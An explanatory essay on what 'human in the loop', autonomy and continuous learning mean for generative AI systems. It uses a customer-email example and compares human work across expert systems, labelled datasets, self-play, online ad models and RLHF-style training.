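# Human oversight in generative AI: who is in the loop, how much the system does alone, and whether it keeps learning

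## What human in the loop, autonomy and learning mean

Generative AI is software trained on large amounts of existing material to produce new text, code, images or sound. It is often described as keeping a human in the loop, needing less human intervention than earlier AI, and learning continuously from data. Parts of that description appear in marketing, the press and law. Google Workspace, Google's office software, tells customers that with a human in the loop the AI is "always steered by expert judgment". *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (Axios, 2025) reported that agents, a newer kind of AI assistant, require less supervision than chatbots, but conceded that nobody has settled who the humans are or what the loop is. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the loop metaphor, points out that the British government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation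 and the EU's AI Act both define AI partly by its autonomy and adaptiveness.

The description contains three claims, and each needs to be checked separately. Whether a person approves the system's output depends on how a firm has arranged its work. How much the system does alone depends on the permissions somebody has given it. Whether it learns depends on whether anything changes the model itself. These can vary independently. For example, a firm can have a reviewer check every output of a model that has not changed for a year, or have no reviewer for a model that its developer updates every month.

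### The parts of a generative system

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 customer emails a day and answers them with a generative system. The system is built around a generative model, a program that takes in text and produces new text in reply. The model picked up its patterns from examples, and nobody wrote rules telling it how to answer a customer whose parcel is late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes the inside of such a model as layers of connected nodes, with a number for the strength of each connection. These numbers, called weights, determine what the model produces from a given input.

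Training is the process that changes a model's weights, or connection strengths. The model processes an example, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its error, and this repeats over billions or trillions of examples. Developers do most of the training in one run of weeks or months, then refine the model in further rounds.

Inference means running a trained model to get an output. It doesn't change the model's weights, so a firm that uses a model to answer 1,000 emails has the same model afterward.

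The context is everything the model receives as input for one output. For the email firm, this could include the firm's instructions, the customer's message, earlier messages in the thread, the order record and the refund policy. Changing the context changes the reply, even though the weights stay the same.

An agent is a generative model that uses tools to take several steps towards a goal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and act within an environment, such as a computer with a web browser and a file system. An agent at the email firm might read a complaint, look up the order, check the policy, pay a refund and write to the customer.

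Each of those actions through software is a tool call. The model produces a request, such as to refund an order, and the software around the model carries it out. This division matters for oversight because the software can hold the request until a person approves it. It is also why the terms "model" and "system" are kept separate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

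### Three jobs under one phrase

The phrase "human in the loop" is older than generative AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and it referred to a different person in each field.

In aviation, the person operates an automated machine and has to prevent unintended harm. The loop is an actual circuit, and Wilson and colleagues reproduce an early drawing of it by the engineer Sheridan and his co-authors. A sensor sends information to a controller, which sends instructions to an actuator (such as a motor), and an extension of the circuit lets a human monitor, operate or reprogram the machine. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) lists the operator's tasks as supervision, handling exceptions, optimisation and maintenance. The operator works for as long as the machine runs and spends most of that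 time watching it.

In the debate about autonomous weapons, the human in the loop is the person who authorises force. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2012 definition from the campaign group Human Rights Watch, which describes human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". This person may have nothing to do with running the machine, but a particular act happens only if they authorise it first.

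In machine learning, "human in the loop" refers to people who label data or give feedback. *Society-in-the-Loop* describes anyone who marks an email as spam as one of many humans in the loop of an algorithm that sorts email. These people supply data that may improve a later version of the algorithm, but they do not supervise it or approve its decisions before it acts. Wilson and colleagues write that learning loops "are not designed to provide oversight".

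"Human in the loop" refers to three jobs, which are done at different times and can go wrong in different ways. An operator can miss a fault while the machine is running. Someone who authorises actions can approve the wrong one. A labeller's mistake causes no immediate harm, but may affect how a retrained model behaves months later. A customer who knows that a firm has filled one of these jobs still doesn't know whether it has filled the other two.

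Current definitions often combine several human jobs. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* covers systems in which humans "provide guidance, correct errors, or make final decisions". Mitchell and colleagues use a similarly wide definition, which includes feedback, validation, decisions and labelling, because they think the three lineages have converged on the user of an AI agent, who is supposed to notice trouble, authorise the important steps and, through their reactions, provide data for further training. This seems to describe what agent users now face, but the wide definition is close to useless as a product label, since a vendor could truthfully apply it to a system whose only human contribution was the labelling of training data two years earlier.

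The label can also affect people's legal protections. Wilson and colleagues note that some protections in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". On their reading, a firm that places a person somewhere in the process can leave the people affected without those protections, whatever that person does.

The narrower definition of human in the loop in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is better for judging a system in use. Under this definition, people keep decision-making authority by reviewing and approving actions before the system executes them, so a step does not take effect until a person has acted on it.

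Some researchers would go further and change the term. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that in many systems labelled human-in-the-loop, a person is in control and the AI supports that person, so the AI is in the loop. Wilson and colleagues would drop the metaphor for decision systems. They argue that a robot's control circuit returns to its starting point, whereas a decision about a person usually does not flow back to the source of the information. Their point about the shape of the process is fair, but the phrase is so common in law and product documents that anyone assessing a system will meet it, and the practical remedy is to ask which step the person controls.

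### In, on and out of the loop

Two companion phrases come from the same engineering and military debates. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) sets out all three arrangements for machines that observe and act:

- With a human in the loop, the machine takes no action without a person's approval. This suits separate decisions with plenty of time between them, such as planning a trajectory.
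- With a human on the loop, the machine acts independently while a person receives status updates and gives guidance. This suits cases where people cannot decide fast enough or where not every decision needs approval.
- With a human out of the loop, the machine observes and acts on its own, perhaps after some initial guidance.

The three arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing. The action waits if the person is in the loop and goes ahead if they are on the loop. Out of the loop, nobody is in a position to respond. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) attributes the appeal of the on-the-loop arrangement to scale and efficiency, since one person can watch over many more actions than they could approve.

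A person on the loop has to learn of an action in time and have the means to stop it. Otherwise, they may be a supervisor in name only. In 2015, Human Rights Watch counted weapons as fully autonomous if human supervision was so limited that people were effectively "out-of-the-loop", according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology.

Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which part of a task is considered. *Principles into Practice*, a set of teaching material on military ethics, illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. A pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates the intercept. A human is in the loop for the decision to launch but not for the guidance to the target.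 Similarly, an office employee who tells an AI agent to settle a complaint, and leaves it to choose the amount of compensation, is in the loop for starting the job but not for deciding the amount.

### Three set-ups for 1,000 emails

The email firm could arrange its system in three ways. In set-up A, the system drafts a reply to each email, and staff read the draft, edit it if they wish and send it. In set-up B, the system sends routine replies by itself but needs an employee's approval before it pays a refund. In set-up C, the system sends every reply and pays refunds by itself, and staff read a log of its actions once a day.

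| Set-up | What the system does without approval | What waits for an employee | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Writes drafts | Every reply | In the loop for each email |
| B | Sends routine replies | Refunds | In the loop for refunds, out of it for routine replies |
| C | Sends replies and pays refunds | Nothing | Out of the loop for each email; able to change or stop the system later |

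Set-up A is the clearest case of a human in the loop, but it requires staff to make 1,000 decisions a day. Whether they can make that many decisions well needs testing. On the view of Natarajan and colleagues, one might also describe A as staff answering email with a machine's help. That description fits an employee who reads the customer's message and forms a view before looking at the draft, but it fits less well if the employee just glances at the draft and clicks.

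The phrase "asks before refunds" leaves out how set-up B decides which emails are routine. If the model does the sorting, no person approves it. A reply that wrongly refuses a refund involves no payment, so it could go out as routine, and the employee who approves refunds would never see it.

In set-up C, staff are not on the loop for an individual email, although a manager might say they are because they monitor the system. By the time anyone opens the daily log, the customer has read the reply and the refund has gone out. Staff can write again, try to recover the money or switch the system off before the next day's emails, so they have some control over the system across days but none over any single action. Wilson and colleagues distinguish a loop that carries information from one that carries control. A daily log carries only information, whereas a live queue with a ten-minute delay and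 a stop button would carry both and put staff fully on the loop.

### Autonomy is a setting, capability is not

All three set-ups could run on the same model with the same weights. They differ in what the surrounding software allows. In B, the software holds a call to the refund tool until an employee responds, while in C the call goes through without that step.

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person's approval, while capability is how much it can do and how well. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose a system's autonomy independently of its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator may run in the background all day with no supervision. Feng and colleagues use the calculator example to separate autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to carry out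 intentional actions, which grows with the tools an agent has. Besides choosing the model, the email firm can therefore either withhold the refund tool or supply it and require approval for its use.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework for organisations that deploy agents, makes the same distinction with two ratings, one for an agent's technical capability and one for the autonomy an organisation allows it. The framework sets a maximum level of autonomy for each capability level, so a weak agent should not get wide permissions, but an organisation may always grant less than the maximum. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) supports the distinction with a pilot study that rated the autonomy of agent applications by inspecting their code. If the code around a model shows how autonomous it is, then someone chose that level of autonomy and can change it. Formal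 scales of autonomy build on this distinction.

In practice the two tend to rise together. The AI company Anthropic measured how its own employees used its coding agent, Claude Code, from August to December 2025. The agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they currently exercise. These figures come from the company that sells the product and describe its own staff, who know it unusually well. A drop in interventions can also reflect a better model, users who trust it more, or both. The email firm could cut its interventions from 1,000 a day to none by moving from A to C, without any improvement in the model.

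Published material often blurs this distinction. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, finds that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a high "autonomy" score may only show that an agent completes difficult tasks. Some definitions blur it too. Both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) define an AI agent as a system that works "with little to no human oversight". Read strictly, that would exclude a system that asks before every step, even if it had the same model and tools as one that never asks. Feng and colleagues leave oversight out of their definition, so one can call a system an agent first and then find out how much it may do.

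### What counts as learning

In ordinary speech, a system has learned something if it does better today than yesterday. A generative system can do this in two ways, through a change in its weights or a change in its context. Suppose the email firm shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and adds the new policy to the documents the model reads. The next reply can state the new period correctly, although no training has taken place. If someone removes the document, the model has no record of the change. Saved notes and document searches work the same way.

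When an employee in set-up A rewrites a clumsy draft, the customer gets a better email, but the correction doesn't by itself train the model. It changes the weights of the model in use only if someone saves it, collects it with others and trains the model on them, and the firm then starts using the new version. Wilson and colleagues therefore advise anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop" to ask whether it refers to training or to inference. It can refer to both. If the firm or its supplier keeps the staff's approvals and edits for training, an employee who clicks "send" on a mediocre draft at the end of a long shift also labels that draft as a good one.

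## How much human work earlier AI needed

The claim that generative AI needs less human intervention than earlier AI leaves unclear which earlier AI is meant and at what stage people intervened. People can work on a system while they build it (by writing rules or labelling examples), while it runs (by checking or approving what it produces) and when it needs updating. A system can need a lot of work at one stage and almost none at another. For instance, if the email firm buys a ready-made model, it does none of the building, but its staff still make 1,000 decisions a day in set-up A.

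### Rules written by hand

An expert system applies rules that people have written down. In the late 1970s the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) wanted one for its VAX machines, which it assembled to each customer's order. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes the program, which DEC called XCON. It took an order, determined what changes the order needed for the machine to work, and drew diagrams of how the components fitted together. A simplified rule might be that if an order includes a disk drive but no cable for it, the program adds the cable. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, a typical machine had about 90 components, and DEC's manufacturing staff used the program regularly from January 1980.

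Most of the human work went into the rules. DEC had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the task. McDermott's team then gathered the knowledge from DEC's specialists, who sometimes disagreed about the best configuration, and delivered a version with about 750 rules. That version could handle many orders, but DEC had to extend and refine it before relying on it, and it eventually grew to about 2,500 rules.

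Once the rules existed, XCON could work out configurations in bulk. According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university's summary of the case, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and DEC was saving an estimated $25 million a year. That accuracy implies between 1,600 and 4,000 faulty configurations. People in the plant still had to read the diagrams and build the machines, but staff no longer had to work out each configuration themselves.

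XCON did not learn from those 80,000 orders. When its rules no longer fitted, people had to change them, and the same summary lists expensive rewriting among the system's shortcomings. If "earlier AI" means expert systems, it needed a lot of human work to build and update.

### Labels supplied by people

A supervised classifier learns to sort things into categories from examples labeled with the right answer. In many older classifiers, people also chose the features, the properties of each example that the model receives as input. For an email, a feature might be whether the word "refund" appears. Neural networks that take an image's pixels as input removed much of the work of choosing features, but they needed a very large number of labels.

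ImageNet, a database of photographs that Jia Deng and colleagues presented in 2009, required millions of human judgements. It then held 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. The team collected candidate images from web search engines and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to confirm whether each image showed the intended object. Several people judged each image because any one of them could be wrong. Even three votes for each image kept would come to 9.6 million judgements, not counting votes on rejected images.

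People are in the loop here only as labellers, and their work ends before the classifier goes into use. A firm can then run the model on new images indefinitely without them, although adding a category usually requires more labels from people.

Active learning is a way to get by with fewer labels. The software uses the model's own uncertainty to pick the examples that a person should label next. Suppose the email firm wants a classifier that separates refund requests from other emails, and has 10,000 old emails without labels:

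1. Staff label 200 emails chosen at random.
2. The firm trains a classifier on those 200.
3. The classifier gives each remaining email a probability of being a refund request.
4. The software picks the 50 emails with probabilities closest to 0.5. An email at 0.97 would probably add little, whereas one at 0.52 is close to a coin toss for the classifier, so its label is likely to be informative.
5. Staff label those 50, the firm retrains the classifier on all 250, and the cycle repeats until accuracy on a separate test set stops improving or the budget runs out.

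The weak point is step 4, because a classifier can be confident and wrong. If some customers ask for their money back in words that the first 200 emails did not contain, the classifier may score their emails at 0.03, and the software will not pick them. Adding some random emails to each batch reduces this risk. The test set should also be a random sample, because the emails picked in step 4 are harder than average and would give a misleading estimate of accuracy.

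### Self-play without human examples

Some earlier systems needed no human examples. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from the AI company DeepMind, started from databases of games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, was given only the rules of each game.

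AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search procedure uses these to simulate how the game might continue, then selects each move for both sides. When the game ends, the rules determine the result. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring the estimate closer to that result and the move probabilities closer to those the search produced. The error in the estimate is the squared difference between the estimate and the result. For example, if the network estimated 0.2 for a position and the player to move went on to win, the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

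AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, nearly 2.9 billion in total, and no person had to label any of them. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, the champion program of 2016, after four hours of training. Once fully trained, it played 100 chess games against Stockfish without a loss, and lost eight of 100 shogi games to Elmo, the leading shogi program. The programs ran on different hardware, so the Stockfish match is an imperfect comparison of the two methods, but it does show that very strong chess was possible without human examples. The best earlier chess programs had relied on decades of refinement by human experts.

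People still designed the search, the network and the way it represents a board, and Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the games. A larger limit is that self-play needs a substitute for human labels. The rules of chess provide a perfect one without any human labelling. No such rules exist for judging a reply to a customer whose parcel is late, so the email firm could not train a model by letting it write to itself.

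Silver and colleagues write that AlphaZero maintains a single network that is "updated continually", which can easily mislead because it describes training. The older AlphaGo Zero replaced its best player only when a new one beat it by a set margin, and the team dropped that test for AlphaZero. They used fully trained copies for the matches against Stockfish and Elmo.

### Learning from a live stream

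Advertising systems are the clearest case of earlier AI that learned while in use. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the model that Google used to choose advertisements for its search pages. When someone searches, the system collects ads whose advertisers have chosen matching keywords. The model estimates the probability that the person will click on each ad, and an auction combines those estimates with the advertisers' bids to determine which ads appear, in what order and at what price. Whether the person clicks then becomes the label for a new training example, so users label the data without being asked.

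The basic method is called online learning, where "online" means that the model trains on examples one after another as they arrive. After each example the weights change according to this rule:

**new weights = old weights − step size × gradient**

The gradient shows how the error would change if each weight went up slightly. In this kind of model, the gradient for one weight is (p − y) × x, where p is the predicted probability of a click, y is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and x is the value of that weight's feature.

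A model that predicts ad clicks might have a single feature with the value 1 and a weight of −2. The logistic function converts the −2 into a probability, 1/(1 + e²) = 0.119, or an 11.9% chance of a click. If the user clicks, the gradient is 0.119 − 1 = −0.881. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is −2 + 0.0881 = −1.912, and the next prediction for the same kind of ad is 12.9%. If the user doesn't click, the gradient is 0.119 and the next prediction falls to 11.8%. A click changes this model much more than the absence of one because the predicted chance of a click was low.

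Google's version had billions of weights and a more elaborate rule that sets many of them to exactly zero to save memory. Without the zeroing, it is identical to the rule above. McMahan and colleagues also gave each weight its own step size, so that weights for rare features change faster than weights for features that have appeared millions of times. This reduced their measure of ranking error by 11.2%, and they considered even a 1% reduction large.

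Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, describe a later system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, which recommends items such as short videos and ads. The model first trains on stored historical data. After it goes live, a second stage begins:

1. The system logs what each user does (a click or a like, for example) and matches it with the data the model had when it made the recommendation.
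2. Each matched pair becomes a training example, which a training copy of the model uses straight away.
3. At regular intervals the training copy sends its changed weights to the copy that serves users, without interrupting the service.

The system sends weights tied to particular users and items every minute or so, and the shared layers of the network, which change slowly, once a day. Sending everything would be impractical because ByteDance's models take up several terabytes. According to the paper, 100,000 changed entries a minute would come to about 400 megabytes.

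### Running with nobody reading each decision

McMahan and colleagues report that Google's model made "many billions" of predictions a day. A person reading one prediction a second for eight hours would get through 28,800, so reading a billion a day would take about 35,000 people. Nobody could have approved each prediction, and the auction ran without such approval.

Advertisers also chose keywords and set bids. Many developers maintained the thousands of input signals that fed hundreds of active models, with automatic alerts to flag problems. Engineers compared versions of a model by country and by search topic, because an overall gain could hide a loss in one group. All of this is oversight of the system as a whole, and it resembles the daily log in set-up C more than the approvals in set-up A.

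Generative AI can therefore involve more human work than earlier AI. A firm whose staff approve every drafted email uses more human intervention per decision than Google's advertising system did in 2013. The firm has good reason to do this, because a wrong answer about a refund can cost a customer money, whereas a badly chosen ad costs very little. The older system lacked review because it made many decisions with low stakes, which doesn't show that a system writing to customers can do without it.

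### Continuous learning in practice

Both Google's model and Monolith changed their weights because of what users did, which is learning in the strict sense. Whether it improved the predictions is a separate question, and Liu and colleagues tested it in two ways. They first simulated live training on a public dataset of ad clicks, with five days of data for the initial training and two days fed in gradually. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one:

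| Time between updates | AUC with online training | AUC without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Online training helped at every interval, although shortening the interval from one hour to 30 minutes added almost nothing. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, the improvement in AUC was far larger, between 14% and 18% on each of seven days. The live test is closer to real use, but it covers only one model at a company that sells the system. The results are stronger evidence that online training helps than of how much it helps.

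Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit of continuous training to how quickly users' interests change. They argue that patterns in language and images barely shift over centuries, while a person's interest can move within a minute. This plausibly explains why recommenders adopted continuous training when other models did not, but they understate how quickly the information expressed in language goes out of date. The email firm's refund policy, for example, may change within a month.

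Many systems are replaced on a schedule, though they appear to learn continuously. Taboola, a company that recommends articles and ads, used to train hundreds of click models from scratch every day on the previous two weeks of data. *An Incremental Learning framework for Large-scale CTR Prediction* (2022) describes Taboola's move to a method that needs less computation, in which each new model starts from the weights of an earlier one and trains only on fresh data. A second model acts as a teacher to help the new one keep what the earlier one learned. This is continual learning, which means repeatedly updating a model's weights on new data while keeping what it learned before.

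Google's ads models still "require continuous online training", according to *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation and Auction Scoring* (2025). *TAGR* (2026) describes an advertising model at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company with more than 400 million daily users, that trains on streaming logs of user activity and periodically sends new weights to the servers. TAGR is a generative model, although it generates codes that identify ads and does not write text. So a generative model can learn continuously if a company builds the infrastructure for it. Most text models instead reach users through periodic releases.

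A recommender can also respond to new behaviour without further training. *X-split Argus* (Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes an ad-ranking model that handles about 100,000 requests a second. The model's input includes each user's most recent actions, so its predictions can reflect a new interest while its weights stay the same.

Some systems also install updates without a person. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a model that predicts how fast computing jobs will run on different hardware. A scheduled process retrains it every night on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 attempted jobs, and then switches the production system to the new version without changing the code. The process keeps each version for a limited time so staff can reproduce earlier results. *Online Prediction System for Proactive Autoscaling* (2026) describes a model that forecasts demand for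 computing capacity and adapts to a new traffic pattern in 1–1.5 hours, compared with 24–48 hours for its predecessor. The paper presents storing no models as an advantage, but without them, anyone investigating an earlier bad forecast would have no copy of the model that made it.

New data can make a model worse, so it seems too confident to claim, as the same paper does, that continuous retraining removes the need for separate checks on whether the data has changed. *Patching the Blind Spots* (2026) compares ways of updating an industrial fraud detector. One carefully tuned round of further training cut recall (the share of fraud that the detector catches) by an average of 7.69% at the same precision (the share of its alarms that are correct). Full retraining cut precision by 41.73% at the same recall. Leaving the detector unchanged and adding a layer of rules on top raised recall by 2.26%.

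The paper attributes this to selection bias, meaning that the training examples were not representative of the cases the detector had to classify. More training on such examples reinforces the bias, whatever the step size. A system that acts on its own predictions can create this problem. For example, a bank that blocks a payment may never find out whether it was legitimate. McMahan and colleagues faced a version of this problem because their model helped determine which ads appeared, and therefore which clicks it would later train on. They concluded that this feedback loop made theoretical guarantees impossible for their method of correcting the model's probabilities.

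### Human work by stage

The table compares the four kinds of system. "Running" refers to human work on individual decisions, leaving aside general monitoring and repairs.

| Kind of system | Building | Running | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system (XCON) | Very high: specialists supply the knowledge and engineers write hundreds of rules | Low: the program works out the configuration, and staff build from its diagrams | High: people rewrite the rules |
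| Supervised classifier (trained on ImageNet) | Very high: paid workers make millions of judgements; active learning can reduce the number | None needed for each prediction | High for new categories, which need new labels |
| Self-play (AlphaZero) | Low for examples, which the program generates; high for design | None needed for each move | None during play, because the weights are fixed; engineers decide whether to train again |
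| Live stream (Google's click model, Monolith) | High: engineers build the data pipeline and choose the input signals | None for each ad or post | Low for each update, which is automatic and uses labels from users' actions; high when engineers redesign the model |

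## Where people work in building a generative model

The builders of XCON and ImageNet needed people to supply rules or labels for one task at a time. Developers of generative models get most of what a model learns from existing text, without labels. They pay people mainly afterwards, to help turn the model into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Krishnamurthy (2026) calls these two stages pretraining and alignment training in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, a mathematical review of the field. People do different jobs in each stage, and software has taken over some of the work in both.

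### Pretraining uses text as its own label

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a typical model has a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The right answer is whichever token comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the text.

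Training reduces a measure of error called the loss, which adds up one term for each token in the text:

**loss = −Σ log P(next token, given the tokens before it)**

A model might be trained on the sentence "Your parcel will arrive tomorrow", with each word treated as one token. If the model gives "soon" a probability of 0.30 and "tomorrow" 0.20 after "Your parcel will arrive", the actual next word, "tomorrow", adds −ln 0.20 = 1.61 to the loss. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make "tomorrow" more likely after those words. At a probability of 0.40, "tomorrow" would add only 0.92. The model is also trained to predict "parcel", "will" and "arrive" from the words before them.

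According to Krishnamurthy, developers train models on 1 to 20 trillion tokens. Someone reading five tokens a second without a break would need more than 6,300 years to read one trillion. People therefore could not label all the data, or read it all before training to check it.

People still make decisions that affect the whole model. According to Axios, they decide what it should achieve and what safeguards it should have. They also choose which sources and languages to include in the training data, and set the rules by which software removes duplicates, spam or offensive pages. A filter that discards online forums as low quality, for instance, might discard most of the examples of annoyed customers describing a problem in their own words. The developer may not notice this until much later, if at all.

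A pretrained model continues text, which isn't the same as being helpful. Given a customer's complaint, it might produce a second complaint, because complaints often appear next to each other on web pages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described this mismatch and a way to reduce it, and introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The paper is old by the field's standards, but it contains an unusually full account of the human work.

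### People write model answers

OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, whom it hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. For the first stage, instruction training, the contractors responded to prompts (instructions or questions) with the answers they thought a good assistant would give. OpenAI then trained the model further on these examples to make it more likely to give the written answer to each prompt.

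| Stage of InstructGPT | Training prompts | What the contractors did |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction training | 12,725 | Wrote an answer |
| Fitting the reward model | 33,207 | Ranked between four and nine answers from a model |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing: the reward model scored the answers |

The contractors wrote somewhat less than the first row suggests. Many of their instructions came with sample questions and answers, and the team made several training prompts from one instruction by swapping the samples. The answers were also short. Half of the answers to prompts that the contractors had written themselves had 18 tokens or fewer, about one short sentence.

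### People rank answers, and a reward model imitates them

It is often easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this in three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a person ranks them.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. It takes in a prompt and an answer and produces a score.
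3. The first model writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Ranking produces a lot of data from each prompt. Four ranked answers give six pairs to compare, and nine give 36, so the 33,207 prompts yielded between about 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

The reward model turns scores into predictions with the Bradley–Terry formula, where rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B:

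**P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))**

Suppose a reward model scores two draft replies to a customer whose parcel is late. Draft A gives a new delivery date and scores 2.5, while draft B only apologises and scores 1.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a labeller would choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 1/1.368, or about 0.73. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a difference of 3 would give 0.95.

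Developers fit the reward model with the same kind of loss as in pretraining, −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model assigned to the labeller's choice. This pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the labeller prefers A and 1.31 if the labeller prefers B, in which case training moves the scores towards B. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102.5 and 101.5 would give the same prediction. A score on its own therefore doesn't measure whether an answer is true or good enough to send.

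In the third step, no person reads the model's answers. The algorithm maximises the score minus a penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its instruction-trained version. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards strange text that happens to score well.

A small amount of human work had a large effect. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Instruction training and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. Most of the labellers came from the team that had supplied the training data, but a separate group that had supplied none gave similar results.

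The labellers' disagreements also affected the reward model. Pairs of contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, but to save money the team had a single contractor label most comparisons, so many labels record one person's choice where a colleague would have chosen differently. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labellers left out of training, the models correctly predicted 69.6% of their choices.

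The written instructions for labellers can also change how a model answers. During training, OpenAI told its 40 contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness, then reversed the order for the final evaluation. It also told them to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the model hedged on simple questions.

Developers can now skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on the pairs of answers. Krishnamurthy derives the loss for this training from the Bradley–Terry formula. A person or a machine must still judge which answer in each pair is better.

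### Models take over some of the ranking

Models increasingly compare answers in place of people. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write principles and a model applies them when choosing between answers. Under one such principle, the model might choose the answer that acknowledges uncertainty more honestly. A few pages of principles replace tens of thousands of human rankings, but a badly worded principle can affect every comparison, whereas a careless labeller affects only some.

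In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and model feedback at equal cost. They estimated that a comparison labelled by a person costs $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid its workers. A conversation and comparison produced entirely by models cost about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries. With $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones for general helpfulness.

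The team trained three small open models on each kind of data. Another model judged how often their answers beat a reference answer, which gave each model a win rate. Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data did little at those budgets. At $13,000 it beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never matched synthetic data on summaries. One model's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% with 230 human examples and took about 6,000 examples to recover.

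This is fairly good evidence in favour of synthetic feedback for a developer with little money, but weaker evidence about the largest models, which the study did not cover. A model also judged the results, and its preferences may be similar to those of the models that produced the synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues checked its judgments against those of two of the paper's authors on 50 comparisons per task. It agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, which is reassuring, although 50 is a small sample.

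To automate the labelling, the team had a model compare each pair 32 times, in random order, and took the majority vote. On helpfulness, an average of 92% of the votes matched the majority. ImageNet's builders also collected several votes per image, but from different people, who would tend to make different mistakes. Asking one model 32 times removes random variation but leaves any consistent error in place.

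### Programs check mathematics and code

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so no one has to judge it. Krishnamurthy describes a model making several attempts at a school mathematics problem, while a program extracts the final number from each attempt and compares it with the known answer. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0. For code, the program can run tests.

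The model learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25. The correct attempts are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below, so training makes the successful approach more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

This is similar to AlphaZero's training, with an answer key replacing the rules of chess. The main difference is that people have to keep supplying new problems at the right level of difficulty. Barber and Denain spoke or corresponded with 18 people in this business for a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI. Several wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds in about 70% of attempts.

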